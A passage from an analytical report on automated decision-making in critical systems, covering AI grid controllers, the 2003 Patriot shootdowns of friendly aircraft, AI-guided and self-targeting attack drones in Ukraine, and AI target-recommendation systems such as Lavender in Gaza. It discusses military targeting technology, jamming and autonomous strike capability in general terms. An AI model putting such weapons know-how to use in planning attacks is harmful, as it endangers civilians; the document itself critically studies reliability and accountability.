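However, duties about results mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. A controller that causes a major blackout once in 20 years on average has about a 61 percent chance of causing none in its first ten years. Its owner could appear fully compliant for those ten years without ever having shown that the controller was safe. Compliant equipment can also share an undetected flaw. During the Blue Cut fire, inverters that had passed their certification tests disconnected together.

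Stewart and colleagues suggest sorting AI uses by the harm a failure could cause. They examined AI that utilities build, buy within commercial tools or install in devices such as smart meters, and broke down each application to see where it needed controls. A tool that writes customers' energy reports can run with little supervision, while AI that controls protective equipment may need conventional backup and a way to return to manual operation. Although the ranking rests on engineering judgement rather than measured failure rates, it directs the most effort to systems that could black out a city.

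They also warn against relying on simulations for the evidence. Simulators often omit unusual events, and their errors can total about 10 percent, so a line simulated at 95 percent of its limit could actually be overloaded. They recommend combining simulation with field data and gradual trials. Their laboratory has started a programme to test AI for grid management, which Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, describes as the first of its kind.

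Stewart and colleagues expect AI to spread faster than regulators can write rules, so they want utilities to adopt engineering controls in the meantime rather than rely on legislation. The data-centre standards suggest that regulators can move fairly quickly once they see a danger. NERC set up its task force on large loads in August 2024, and FERC ordered mandatory standards 23 months later. But by then data centres had already disturbed the grid in Virginia and Texas. Congress likewise made the reliability rules mandatory only after the 2003 blackout.

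The case for a binding rule is therefore strongest for AI that acts without approval on equipment whose failure could spread. The rule could require test evidence that outsiders can examine before the system is used, records of what the system did, and a fallback that the utility has practised. It would leave forecasting and most advisory tools to existing standards. Montana's original bill came close on the last point, and it sensibly required operators to consider the disruption that a shutdown might cause.

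Falling back to human control also requires people who can still run the grid without the AI. Stewart and colleagues worry that growing reliance on AI could leave staff with a poorer understanding of the underlying system. A utility would therefore have to let its operators run the grid by hand from time to time, even when the AI was working well.

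## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

Armed forces let software make some split-second decisions long before grid operators began testing learned controllers. Of the military cases, Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence system, has had the fullest public inquiries. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data, so these were not AI failures in the modern sense. But the crews had to watch a fast machine and stop it when it was wrong, and many plans for AI weapons give people the same job.

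### How a battery chose its targets

A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and the software classifies each track as an aircraft or a type of missile. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, explains that the classification depends on how the object is flying, where it came from and whether it is following the rules for friendly air traffic. The crew sees the result as a symbol on a screen.

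The battery can also send an aircraft a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct reply shows that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply does not prove that it is hostile, because its equipment may be broken or the battery may lack the right codes. Coalition forces in Iraq used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot over more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the shot, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless the operator stops it. The crew can still abort a missile in flight, but automatic mode gives them few chances to influence what the software does.

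Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and the Army's early guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and appeared to do well. The Army then cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced people, but its confidence in the system rested on doubtful evidence. Official statistics credited Patriot with destroying 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia, while *Meaning-less Human Control* cites a congressional report that put Patriot's success rate in the war below 9 percent.

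### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 equipment before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

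As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the programmed description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar and so threatens the battery. The Patriot crew, watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent a Mode 4 query and got no reply. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, although a complete power failure on the Tornado would presumably have disabled that mode too. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and the missile struck the aircraft at 17,938 feet. Both men on board died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

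The board describes the crew launching the missile, which suggests that a person approved the shot. It lists "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about the air traffic around them.

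The board put the time available for the decision at about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds for the same engagement. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but nothing published reconciles them. The board thought the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, so a short wait would probably have saved it. But the Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

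The classification rules worked as engineers had specified, but they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. This was a validation failure like the one at Blue Cut, where inverters operated as configured, but the settings did not suit the grid. With narrower rules, however, the system would not recognise a real missile flying slightly outside the description, and that missile could destroy the battery.

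### The F/A-18

Commanders responded to the first loss by putting launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This was meant to let people recheck each target before firing, but it failed within days.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that his last e-mail home listed American Patriots among his main worries. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's findings that one battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target, and each report made the other units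 more confident that the aircraft was a missile.

Hawley gives a different account of the first step, in which electromagnetic interference between radars created a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the engagement at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare to fire, but the batteries under his command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. He either did not know which mode they were in or had forgotten. The missile it fired was Patriot's newest type, which carries its own small radar for the final approach. The missile searched for the ballistic missile, did not find it, and locked on to the F/A-18.

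White's father said in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* that White saw two missiles launch and tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds. The same report quotes Central Command's finding that staff had violated the procedure for bringing the battery to launch status. The summary did not specify the violation, though Hawley's account of the misunderstood order is consistent with the finding.

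The two accounts differ on whether the software mistook an aircraft for a missile or displayed a missile that did not exist. Both errors are plausible. *Meaning-less Human Control* quotes a reporter who travelled with Patriot batteries and described screens that sometimes showed missiles where nothing was flying and at other times labelled American aircraft as missiles. In either case, the second battery was a weak check on the first because both used the same kind of radar and software.

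### Why a small error rate was not small enough

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by a single aircraft) and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days of war. It rounded the ratio to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, though its counts give about 4,600.

Suppose each of F friendly sorties has a probability p of looking like a missile, and the software also recognises all E enemy missiles. The expected number of false alarms is F × p, and roughly this share of all alarms will point at friends:

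F × p / (F × p + E)

With 41,000 friendly sorties and nine missiles, the results are as follows.

| Chance of error per friendly sortie | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

US batteries fired on 11 targets, and two of them were friendly aircraft. The system made one error per 20,500 sorties, which means it handled 99.995 percent of friendly flights correctly, but 18 percent of its engagements were against friendly aircraft.

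Each flight could also pass several batteries. If all of the roughly 60 batteries had observed every sortie once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, or one loss per 1.2 million. The batteries were too spread out for all of them to observe every sortie, but each could observe the same aircraft repeatedly, and the Defense Science Board also put the number of possible observations in the millions.

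These rates include only mistakes that ended in a shot. The software must have mislabelled friendly aircraft more often, since the reporter saw it happen to aircraft that nobody shot down. The number of those mistakes that crews caught is unknown. The errors were also not independent, because an aircraft with a failed transponder will not reply to any battery it passes.

A commander might reasonably want no more than a 10 percent chance of losing one or more friendly aircraft in a war of this size. That would require an error rate of about one in 400,000 sorties. To demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 1.2 million sorties, or about 30 such wars, without a mistaken shot. Exercises and simulations could supply some of the evidence, but only if they included broken transponders, missing codes and radar interference.

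The calculation also suggests that when friendly flights outnumber missiles by thousands to one, a crew should doubt an alarm triggered by a single track descending towards a friendly air base, even if the software is usually right. Patriot crews had learned to recognise threats in general, but the British board found that their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms.

### The case for letting the machine fire

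Patriot batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims that all nine were successful.

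Hawley, who warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, still thinks some engagements require it. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many calculations in too little time for a person to control each step. When many missiles arrive together, operators who insist on checking every one may be overwhelmed. Weapons that defend a ship or base at close range leave even less time. *Meaning-less Human Control* finds that many of these systems take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The paper expresses doubt that anyone can deliberate in that time, so a human veto over these weapons may be mostly nominal.

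People also misidentify aircraft when no automatic mode is involved. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18 is suspected of shooting down three American F-15s in March 2026. All six crew members survived. In January 2020 an Iranian battery destroyed a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. The battery's operator had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors. Iranian officials said he mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. *Meaning-less Human Control* infers that the battery was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that programmed rules would not have confused them. If so, automatic mode might have avoided the error.

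The strength of this defence depends on how many enemy missiles there are relative to friendly sorties. If an enemy fired 900 missiles while friendly forces flew 4,100 sorties, an error rate of one per 1,000 sorties would produce about four false alarms alongside 900 real ones. The danger to each friendly pilot would be the same as before, but a delay to double-check could let through missiles that kill far more people. In Iraq, with nine missiles in a month, there was much less to gain from firing quickly at every alarm. The Defense Science Board similarly thought that largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq.

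### What changed, and who answered for the deaths

The British board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between those who plan air operations and those who run them. The head of the RAF's Strike Command added that every aircraft should exchange a test query with a control authority after take-off, and that a cockpit warning should appear whenever the IFF failed. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better data links between air-defence systems, and more control for Patriot operators. It was puzzled that nobody had already fixed Mode 4, which had performed badly in many training exercises.

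The fastest change came after the second loss, when the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Approval from higher command often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows, so Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so the restriction was never tested. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

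The Army added satellite radio links at battalion command posts and changed the software that identified and classified tracks. It also introduced a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Weapon Safe does what commanders had wanted standby to do, without the risk that an order to get ready will also fire the missile.

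Training changed less. Instructors began using situations like those of 2003 and teaching crews how to question the software's labels, but courses did not become much longer. In a 2006 test of upgraded software, Hawley's team saw crews shoot down simulated friendly aircraft after errors much like those in Iraq. He reported in 2017 that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Automation bias could therefore still weaken Weapon Safe's protection.

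Nobody appears to have been punished for either loss. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that no one faced charges or discipline. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the missiles in flight, but Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

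Hawley traces the losses to decisions that designers, trainers, testers and commanders had made years earlier, so punishing the crews would not have addressed much of the cause. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army did not fully correct the software or include the warning in crews' training. None of those decision-makers was found personally responsible in the published findings. That comes close to an accountability gap, although military law might have applied to an official who knew of the errors and failed to pass them on. No published inquiry seems to have examined that possibility.

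## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without a pilot

Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose contact with their aircraft just before it reaches the target. Many of these aircraft are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small and cheap, and which a pilot steers by watching live video from an onboard camera. The Russian and Ukrainian armies now fit some of them with computers that can complete the attack after the radio link fails.

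### Why pilots hand over control

A jammer broadcasts radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, which drowns out the pilot's commands. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a think-tank report based on dozens of interviews, reports that Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment. These cut radio links within about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control during the final approach. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes have the same effect, as do hills and buildings that block the signal. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds, during which a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

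Terminal guidance avoids these problems by letting the drone fly the last part of the route itself. The pilot finds a target and locks on from outside the jammer's range. In a $50 to $100 module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm then follows the target through the camera while another flies the drone. A neural network updates the target's outline as the target moves.

The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that both sides have been increasingly interested in such machine vision since at least mid-2023. According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI targeting spread to FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

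Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a Romanian account of a New York Times investigation, describes an attack on a Russian drone team hiding in abandoned warehouses near Kharkiv. Jamming stopped two ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, a drone made by a company led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He selected the target and pressed a button. He lost contact with the drone during its approach, but it flew on and exploded against the building. Another drone filmed the impact, but nobody could tell whether the explosion had hit the soldiers inside.

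### Following a target and choosing one

Onboard software can find the way, follow a target or choose one, and only choosing makes the drone an autonomous weapon system.

Jammers also block satellite positioning, but a drone can still navigate by comparing images from its camera with stored images of the terrain. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone flew part of its route this way in early 2025, but an operator usually controlled the final approach, and analysts had selected the target long before take-off.

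For NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a reporter outside Kyiv watched a pilot select a moving car as the target for a Fourth Law drone. After a red flash confirmed the lock, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone steered itself to the car. Like a fire-and-forget missile, the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the US directive.

A drone that chooses its own target searches an area for objects that match categories it has learned, such as "military truck", and attacks what it finds. People decide the search area and the types of target, but nobody looks at the specific target before the drone attacks it.

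Automatic reacquisition, in which software searches for a target the drone has lost sight of, is hard to classify as either guidance or target selection. If a drone loses sight of its truck behind trees, then finds and attacks a different truck, the software has in effect chosen the target. Experts quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news article, describe reacquisition as a main use of computer vision under jamming.

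Accounts of the Hornet, a drone with a range of up to 200 kilometres, also differ. An analyst at the defence publisher Janes says that Ukraine launches Hornets towards a rough area and AI directs them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, says that such drones home in on targets "semi-autonomously". Neither description makes clear whether a person approves each target.

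### How much guidance improves the hit rate

The most widely quoted figure comes from the CSIS report, which states that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but CSIS did not measure them in trials, and some of those companies sell the technology. "Success" is also loosely defined, since Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" and not on a particular part of a tank.

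CSIS puts the gain from AI guidance at three- to fourfold, which holds only if the starting rate is 20 percent; from 10 percent, it would be seven- or eightfold. Operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, starts from 30 to 50 percent and gives about 80 percent with AI, a 1.6- to 2.7-fold improvement. Guidance therefore probably helps novices much more than experts.

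It is also unclear which flights the interviewees counted. If 30 drones out of 100 crash or never find a target, perfect terminal guidance would still produce only 70 hits. A success rate of 70 to 80 percent is easier to believe if it covers only drones that got close enough to lock on.

Three later reports have made the estimate look better supported than it is, because all three appear to rest on the same interviews. Breaking Defense (2025) reported the CSIS figure when CSIS published it. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* then cited Breaking Defense for a three- to fourfold gain, and The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* repeated the CSIS numbers in April 2026.

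A limited search of reports published up to the end of October 2026 found no independent hit rate from combat that year. The closest evidence is from an official range test run in September by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine and Brave1, a state-backed organisation that supports new military technology (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*). Seven companies each had to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Companies needed two hits in three attempts to pass, and six passed.

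If a drone's true chance of hitting is p and its attempts are independent, it passes such a test with probability 3p² − 2p³.

| True chance of a hit | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 97% |

If each of the seven products hit half the time, the chance of six or more passing would be about 6 percent. So most of them probably hit more often than they missed, at least on that range. But the test could not show whether a product hits 70 percent or 90 percent of the time, and the ministry's announcement does not mention jamming, decoys or bad weather.

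The ministry also says that successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold between January and September. It doesn't give the starting number, and the increase could reflect more launches. RSIS cites 130 medium-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but that figure also leaves out the misses. Better terminal guidance doesn't help drones that air defences shoot down on the way. The British institute RUSI estimates that around 10% of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reach their targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

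A large improvement is likely because a drone that no longer needs its radio link near the target is much harder to jam. The size of the improvement in combat is still unknown.

### What goes wrong

Most published evidence about failures is general descriptions by soldiers and developers. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade ordinary and infrared cameras. The software tracks fast or camouflaged targets poorly and is less reliable in dense city streets. Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 was one of the most widely used guidance systems. A drone using it usually reaches a tank but may miss the weak point the pilot aimed for, so it can disable the tank without destroying it.

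Both armies also use decoys such as inflatable tanks. CSIS lists recognising decoys as a strength of AI but also says decoys confuse recognition software. Both can be true, because a model trained on earlier decoys may recognise those and still attack a new type.

Recognising an object correctly may not be enough to distinguish soldiers from civilians either. The makers of ZIR, another Ukrainian guidance kit, used publicly available images to train it to identify infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. A van near the front may carry soldiers or a family leaving the area. Software can label the van correctly without identifying who is inside, but the duty of distinction depends on who is inside. Neither CSIS nor the ministry gives a count of drones that attacked the wrong object.

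### Evidence that drones have chosen their own targets

Claims of fully autonomous attacks predate the war in Ukraine. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war* cites a report by UN experts suggesting that a Turkish-made drone hunted fighters in Libya in 2020. CSIS concluded in March 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. Two later accounts challenge that conclusion, on very different evidence.

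In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had tested ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. He said the drones were sent into an area with no video link and no operator choosing targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

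There is little evidence for the claim. According to OBOZ.UA's Russian-language summary of the interview, Kokhanovskyy was not present and no recording of the attacks exists. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and he said the victims were several soldiers and one truck. That part of the front was heavily contested, so other weapons could have killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, which gives him a commercial interest in the claim. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) accordingly treats the test as unconfirmed.

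Investigators had physical evidence in the second case. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. According to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believe that people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where its software chose an exact target, most likely propane tanks.

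The drone was one of about six flying together, and none was transmitting radio signals. Drones recovered in the city had no antennas but carried cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the fatal attack was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said it held images of the terrain for navigation and code showing which objects the drone had been trained to attack.

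The code is the best evidence that the drone chose its target, but only Ukrainian officials and the experts working with them have described it. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, which carries a fuller version of the Times report in Romanian, points out that a drone without an antenna might be following a programmed route, but argues that it would not need an Nvidia chip to do that. However, the chip could also have been there to match the ground below with the stored images. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, noted that the Times did not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three civilians.

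Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct, the software selected a tank of gas, not a person. The drone failed to reach the tank because, according to The Insider, it could not manoeuvre around a building beside the petrol station. The attack is the best-documented case of a self-targeting drone killing people in Ukraine, but reports up to the end of October 2026 appear to contain no confirmed case of such a drone selecting a person as its target.

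Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the Times in July that Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system, against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He said it had killed no civilians, but nobody outside the government seems to have checked this. OBOZ.UA had reported in June that the government forbids AI in the final stage of an attack. Terminal guidance is widely used, so the ban presumably covers only the decision to strike. If so, the Crimean trials must have been an exception.

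Responsibility for the Zaporizhzhia deaths may be relatively easy to assign despite the drone's autonomy, because people chose the petrol station and launched the drone. If the station was not a military objective, the attack was unlawful before the software selected a tank there. An accountability gap is more likely when commanders send a drone to search a wide area for military vehicles and it attacks a civilian one, because the commanders can say they never intended to hit it.

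### Testing and approval during a war

No single body in Ukraine certifies these drones the way an aviation authority certifies aircraft. Brave1 assesses proposals for technical merit and for compliance with Ukrainian law, international humanitarian law and NATO-compatible standards, according to The Cairo Review. By early 2025, Brave1 had evaluated more than 500 proposals and approved funding for more than 70. The Ministry of Defence separately registers guidance modules for military service so that units can buy them in quantity. The six companies that succeeded in the September test were recommended for procurement. RBC-Ukraine reports that military units will decide when to use automatic guidance on a mission.

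Some of the preparation is careful. A ministry team called Avengers set common rules for labelling drone footage, including the season and the image resolution. It also keeps a validation set that developers do not train on, which includes tanks in different colours, hidden in bushes or covered by anti-drone nets. Approved companies can train their models on the ministry's footage inside a protected system. Foreign companies can also test products at the front. In May 2026, Brave1 announced that the Dutch company FIDUCIAL Defense had tested its targeting software on a Ukrainian interceptor drone, and called the results strong, according to UNITED24 Media.

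The evidence is still far from a safety case. The September test was the first large-scale test to put every product through the same scenario with clear criteria, but Ukraine had already begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. Each company had at most three attempts, and even three hits would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate was below 63 percent. The vehicle was also a valid target every time, so the test did not measure whether a drone would stay locked on to it if a civilian car drove past.

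Approval also becomes outdated quickly. Developers retrain their models as the enemy changes its camouflage, and sometimes must do so within days. The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones by their sound, needs about a week to collect recordings of a new type before it updates every station remotely. If a guidance module changed that often, the version in use would rarely be the one that passed the test. Fitting a ZIR kit to a new model of drone takes several weeks to a month of manual adjustment, so a test result on one airframe may not apply to another.

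Test results also become less useful as the enemy adapts, and both sides have good reason to hide which paint or netting breaks a drone's lock on its target.

Missing data may be the hardest problem to solve. An attack drone destroys its own computer, and jamming often cuts the video link just as the software takes control, whereas a power grid's recorders keep running through a blackout. Unless a second drone is filming, the pilot may not know whether the first one hit the right truck, hit another or crashed in a field. Errors are the most likely to go unrecorded, so developers will have more footage of successes. They would need to know how often a drone chose the wrong target before anyone could rely on it to choose targets.

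### Sparing civilians and switching modes

Supporters of onboard guidance argue that it protects civilians. CSIS's interviewees said that one or two drones with this guidance could achieve what takes eight or nine without it, which would mean fewer explosives landing in the wrong place. A drone that keeps following a chosen vehicle after losing its signal is also safer than one that drifts off and crashes unpredictably. Kramer reports that some experts would even require weapons to carry AI, since an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit.

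The argument is persuasive when a person has identified a lawful target and the surroundings do not change. But at 90 km/h a drone takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and two minutes to cover the three kilometres that ZIR's makers say it can fly autonomously. If a bus pulls up beside the target in that time and the link is jammed, nobody can call off the attack. Accuracy also does not protect civilians when the people who launch the drone have chosen a civilian target.

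Critics worry that the same equipment could easily begin choosing targets. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that image recognition can let a drone navigate, fly towards a target or choose one. He told CSIS that his company plans to add automatic targeting to its existing guidance, so that a pilot would only need to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The makers of ZIR have a similar aim. An update could move the choice of target from the pilot to the drone without changing the camera or computer.

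Making that change safely would take far more than an update. The software can follow a vehicle that a person has pointed out by tracking one object, but to choose a vehicle itself, it must tell military vehicles from civilian ones in all weathers and ignore decoys. No published test shows that any of these drones can do so reliably. A commander who cared less about mistakes could still let the drones choose targets without waiting for such a test.

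Azhnyuk says people select his drones' targets today, but he argues that Ukraine would lose if Russia let machines decide in microseconds and Ukraine did not. Fedorov made a broader case while he was minister, calling autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons", but some Ukrainian commanders thought his plans were detached from the reality of the trenches, according to Dnes.bg's Bulgarian version of a New York Times profile. Speed is a strong argument for autonomy in drones that intercept other drones. It is a weaker argument for attacks on trucks and trenches, where a pilot can usually choose the target before jamming begins and terminal guidance already solves most of the jamming problem. The case for autonomy is stronger at long range, where a person may have no link to the drone through which to choose a target.

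Human selection of targets can also become a formality without any change in the drone's mode. A soldier quoted by Radio Svoboda in October 2026 praised software that spots a target a kilometre away and draws a square around it, even when the operator may not see the target. If the pilot simply accepts the square, the software has found and identified the target and the pilot has only approved the attack. Automation bias makes that approval a weak check.

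Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a person or the software had chosen a drone's target. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could examine the Russian software only because nobody had encrypted it. Ukrainian companies encrypt theirs to stop Russia from copying it, but this also prevents anyone who recovers a drone from checking how its target was chosen. A limit on target selection by software would therefore be difficult to enforce by inspecting wreckage. Enforcement would depend on armed forces keeping records of each software version and each target selection somewhere other than on the drone.

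## AI that recommends targets in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used AI to propose people and buildings to bomb. The software could not launch an attack, and officers could reject any proposal, so a person formally decided on every strike. But it produced targets much faster than analysts ever had, and people involved in both campaigns have said that colleagues trusted it too much.

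### How software produces a target list

Targeting software combines intelligence such as intercepted calls, phone locations and satellite images, and scores each person or place as a candidate target. Commanders choose a threshold, and candidates that score above it go on a list. An analyst should check each entry against other intelligence before an officer approves it. Other staff locate the target, estimate how many civilians are nearby and choose a weapon.

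Because a person must approve each attack, the software counts as a decision-support system and falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon system. Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), places Israel's Lavender system earlier in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover Lavender, even if the officers approving its targets never looked at the evidence. Those officers would still have to meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

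Lavender proposes people as targets, while a related system called the Gospel proposes buildings and other structures. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024 reported that the Gospel drew on hundreds of smaller prediction programs. One program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits, and a former officer said such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts had found about 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel, which then produced 100 a day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures are for proposed targets, not strikes. But the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) announced on 2 November 2023, less than four weeks into the war, that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

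Lavender was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resemble those members. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, as can frequent changes of phone or address. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist interviewed with Woodcock, identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers have confirmed examples of the group they want to find, but everyone else is unlabelled, so they have no reliable list of civilians on which to measure how often the model wrongly marks one as a militant.

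The war probably made some of these clues less reliable, through distribution shift. Changing phones and moving often might help identify a militant in peacetime, but after the bombing began, displaced families also moved repeatedly and borrowed each other's phones. Human Rights Watch raised this danger in September 2024, although it did not have full access to Lavender's inputs.

### What Israeli officers described

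Most of the public allegations about Lavender come from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language news site Local Call. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. Some of the best-known numbers came from only one or two of the officers.

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four officers |
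| About 10% of those marked had no real link to Hamas's armed wing | Officers describing an internal check |
| A review took about 20 seconds | One officer, describing his own work |
| The army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two officers, who gave different limits |
| The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some commanders | At least two officers |

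The 37,000 figure is the peak number of people marked as potential targets, not the number attacked or killed. The total changed with the score threshold. A senior officer, called B. by the magazine, said that his superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when there were too few, the army attacked people with lower scores. At times the list included police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with Lavender's developers, said the developers had also counted civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives" in the training data, which made the model more likely to mark civilians.

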